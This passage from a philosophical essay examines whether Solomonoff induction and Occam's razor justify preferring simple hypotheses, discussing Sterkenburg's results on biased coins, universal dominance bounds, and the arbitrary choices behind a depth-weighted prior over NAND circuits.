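Sterkenburg (2017) proved in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that the coin generating a machine's input doesn't have to be fair. Suppose it gives 0 with probability 0.9. Inputs of equal length can then differ in probability, and a long input can be more probable than a short one. The tosses begin with twenty zeros 12% of the time, but with a single 1 only 10% of the time. Yet for every universal machine U, there is a universal machine V that produces the same prior from biased tosses as U does from fair ones.

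The converse also holds, so the two coins yield the same class of priors across all universal machines. The theorem covers every computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. For some sources, we must exclude universal machines that depend on codes with probability zero.

John von Neumann's method for getting fair tosses from a biased coin shows why this is plausible. V can take the tosses in pairs, treat 01 as a fair 0 and 10 as a fair 1, and discard 00 and 11. The pairs 01 and 10 each have probability 0.09, so the result is a series of fair tosses, which V can pass to U. Sterkenburg's proof requires more, because V must also be able to imitate every machine on the raw, biased input.

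He concludes that the links to indifference and simplicity, insofar as they depend on the fair coin, are artefacts of one way of writing these priors. A defender can reply that the coin still matters once we fix the machine, and that V is more complicated because it has to undo the bias. But this reply assumes that some machines are more natural than others, so the coin alone can't provide a neutral starting point.

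Kolmogorov hoped that the reasonable machines would differ little from one another. In *Universal Prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg answers that even if we could identify these machines, we would still need to prove that they predict more reliably than other machines. Otherwise, their notion of simplicity would not explain why the predictions succeed.

### Simplicity and the assumption of computability

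*Universal Prediction* also reconstructs an argument that many writings on Solomonoff's theory suggest. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour data with short descriptions and are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to reliable predictions.

Sterkenburg objects that the same predictors can also be described as the weighted averages over all hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with a positive weight for each hypothesis. "Reliable in essentially every case" means reliable whenever one of these hypotheses generates the data. The argument therefore shows only that these predictors do well when the data comes from the kind of source they assume.

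The proof of reliability supports his objection. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the average gives any data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them, so the extra loss is at most log2(1/w) bits. The proof needs w to be positive, but it doesn't need simpler hypotheses to have larger weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this lower bound on the average universal dominance and finds it unclear what Ockham's razor adds.

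He also points out that every probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives probable things short descriptions, so any predictor favours what is simple in some code. Even the prior with 90% on one formula of depth 40 favours simplicity in this sense, because its code can describe that formula with a single bit.

*Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) defends the preference for simplicity by arguing that Kolmogorov complexity is a universal, objective measure. It even calls science the application of Ockham's razor. The invariance theorem supports the claim about Kolmogorov complexity for ever longer sequences, but not for a single finite one.

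A subtler reply is that all mathematical conclusions follow from what was assumed, but mathematics can still be useful by restating an assumption in a more acceptable form. Someone who doubts that the world is simple may find it easier to believe that it is computable. Sterkenburg considers this reply and thinks it depends on whether short descriptions on a universal machine are a natural measure of simplicity, but he finds the case for that inconclusive. The reply seems reasonable as a defence of assuming computability, but it supports all of Solomonoff's priors equally, including those based on very strange machines. *Universal Prediction* therefore gives the stronger argument about the razor, although *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* treats the philosophical question as still open.

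A defender can also argue, without claiming that nature is computable, that the predictor does nearly as well as any computable predictor on any data. The same bound of log2(1/w) bits proves this, and again holds for any positive weights.

In practice, Solomonoff's distribution could at best be an ideal for computable methods to approximate. But Sterkenburg notes that for any computable method, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make that method count as an approximation. The ideal therefore gives little guidance about which method to use. The earlier paper *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues against relying on approximations because different ones need not converge.

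### Reasons to start with simple hypotheses

Some defences of Occam's razor don't claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes one such defence, by Sterkenburg, which uses statistical learning theory and doesn't assume that the truth is simple. The 2025 paper finds this defence's relevance to decisions obscure, partly because "simplicity" is such a vague word.

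Learning theory often relies on counting hypotheses, as in the earlier bounds for learners that pick the shortest description. Short descriptions help in those bounds only because there are few of them. Any other list with the same number of functions, fixed before seeing the data, gives the same guarantee, however complicated the functions are.

A commenter on *A Proof of Occam's Razor* recommended the work of Kevin Kelly, who argues that we reach the truth more efficiently if we start with simple hypotheses, because a complex world can look simple for a long time but a simple world can't look complex. The post's author replied that the post set out to prove something else, since Kelly's argument doesn't make simple hypotheses more probable. His argument is a reason to test them first. *Occam's Razor* (2016) doubts that our shared preference for simplicity has any merit.

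### What normalisation requires of the depth-weighted prior

The depth-weighted prior uses circuits, sorts them by depth, and gives the circuits in each level equal shares. Normalisation requires none of these choices.

Proper priors also exist for programs and for circuits built from other gates. We can sort circuits by size, or by any other measure that puts finitely many circuits at each level, and still get weights that add up to one. Within a level, we could give half the weight to one circuit and divide the rest among the others.

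To apply the principle of indifference, we first have to decide what should get equal shares. At depth 2 with two inputs, we could give equal shares to the 32 NAND formulas, to the 12 that remain if we ignore the order of each gate's inputs, or to the seven functions they compute.

| Function | Share with 32 formulas | Share with 12 formulas | Share with seven functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x; y | 15.6% each | 16.7% each | 14.3% each |
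| "if x then y"; "if y then x" | 18.8% each | 16.7% each | 14.3% each |
| constant 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| AND | 12.5% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| OR | 6.3% | 8.3% | 14.3% |

We also have to decide where one level ends and the next begins. If depths 0 and 1 formed a single level with their combined mass of 3/4, each of its six formulas would weigh 1/8. NAND(x, y) would then weigh as much as the bare input x, instead of a quarter as much.

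Indifference can't set the masses of the levels, because infinitely many equal masses can't add up to one. Lopez-Wild explains in *Testing for Priors* that subjective Bayesians require only coherent probabilities, whereas objective Bayesians look for further rules, such as choosing the prior with the highest entropy among those that meet certain constraints. If we apply this rule to the levels and require an average depth of 1, we get the masses 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But that average is an extra assumption. With an average depth of 3, each mass would be three quarters of the one before. If we apply the rule to single formulas instead, it doesn't pick out one prior, because many priors with an average depth of 1 have infinite entropy, including the depth-weighted one.
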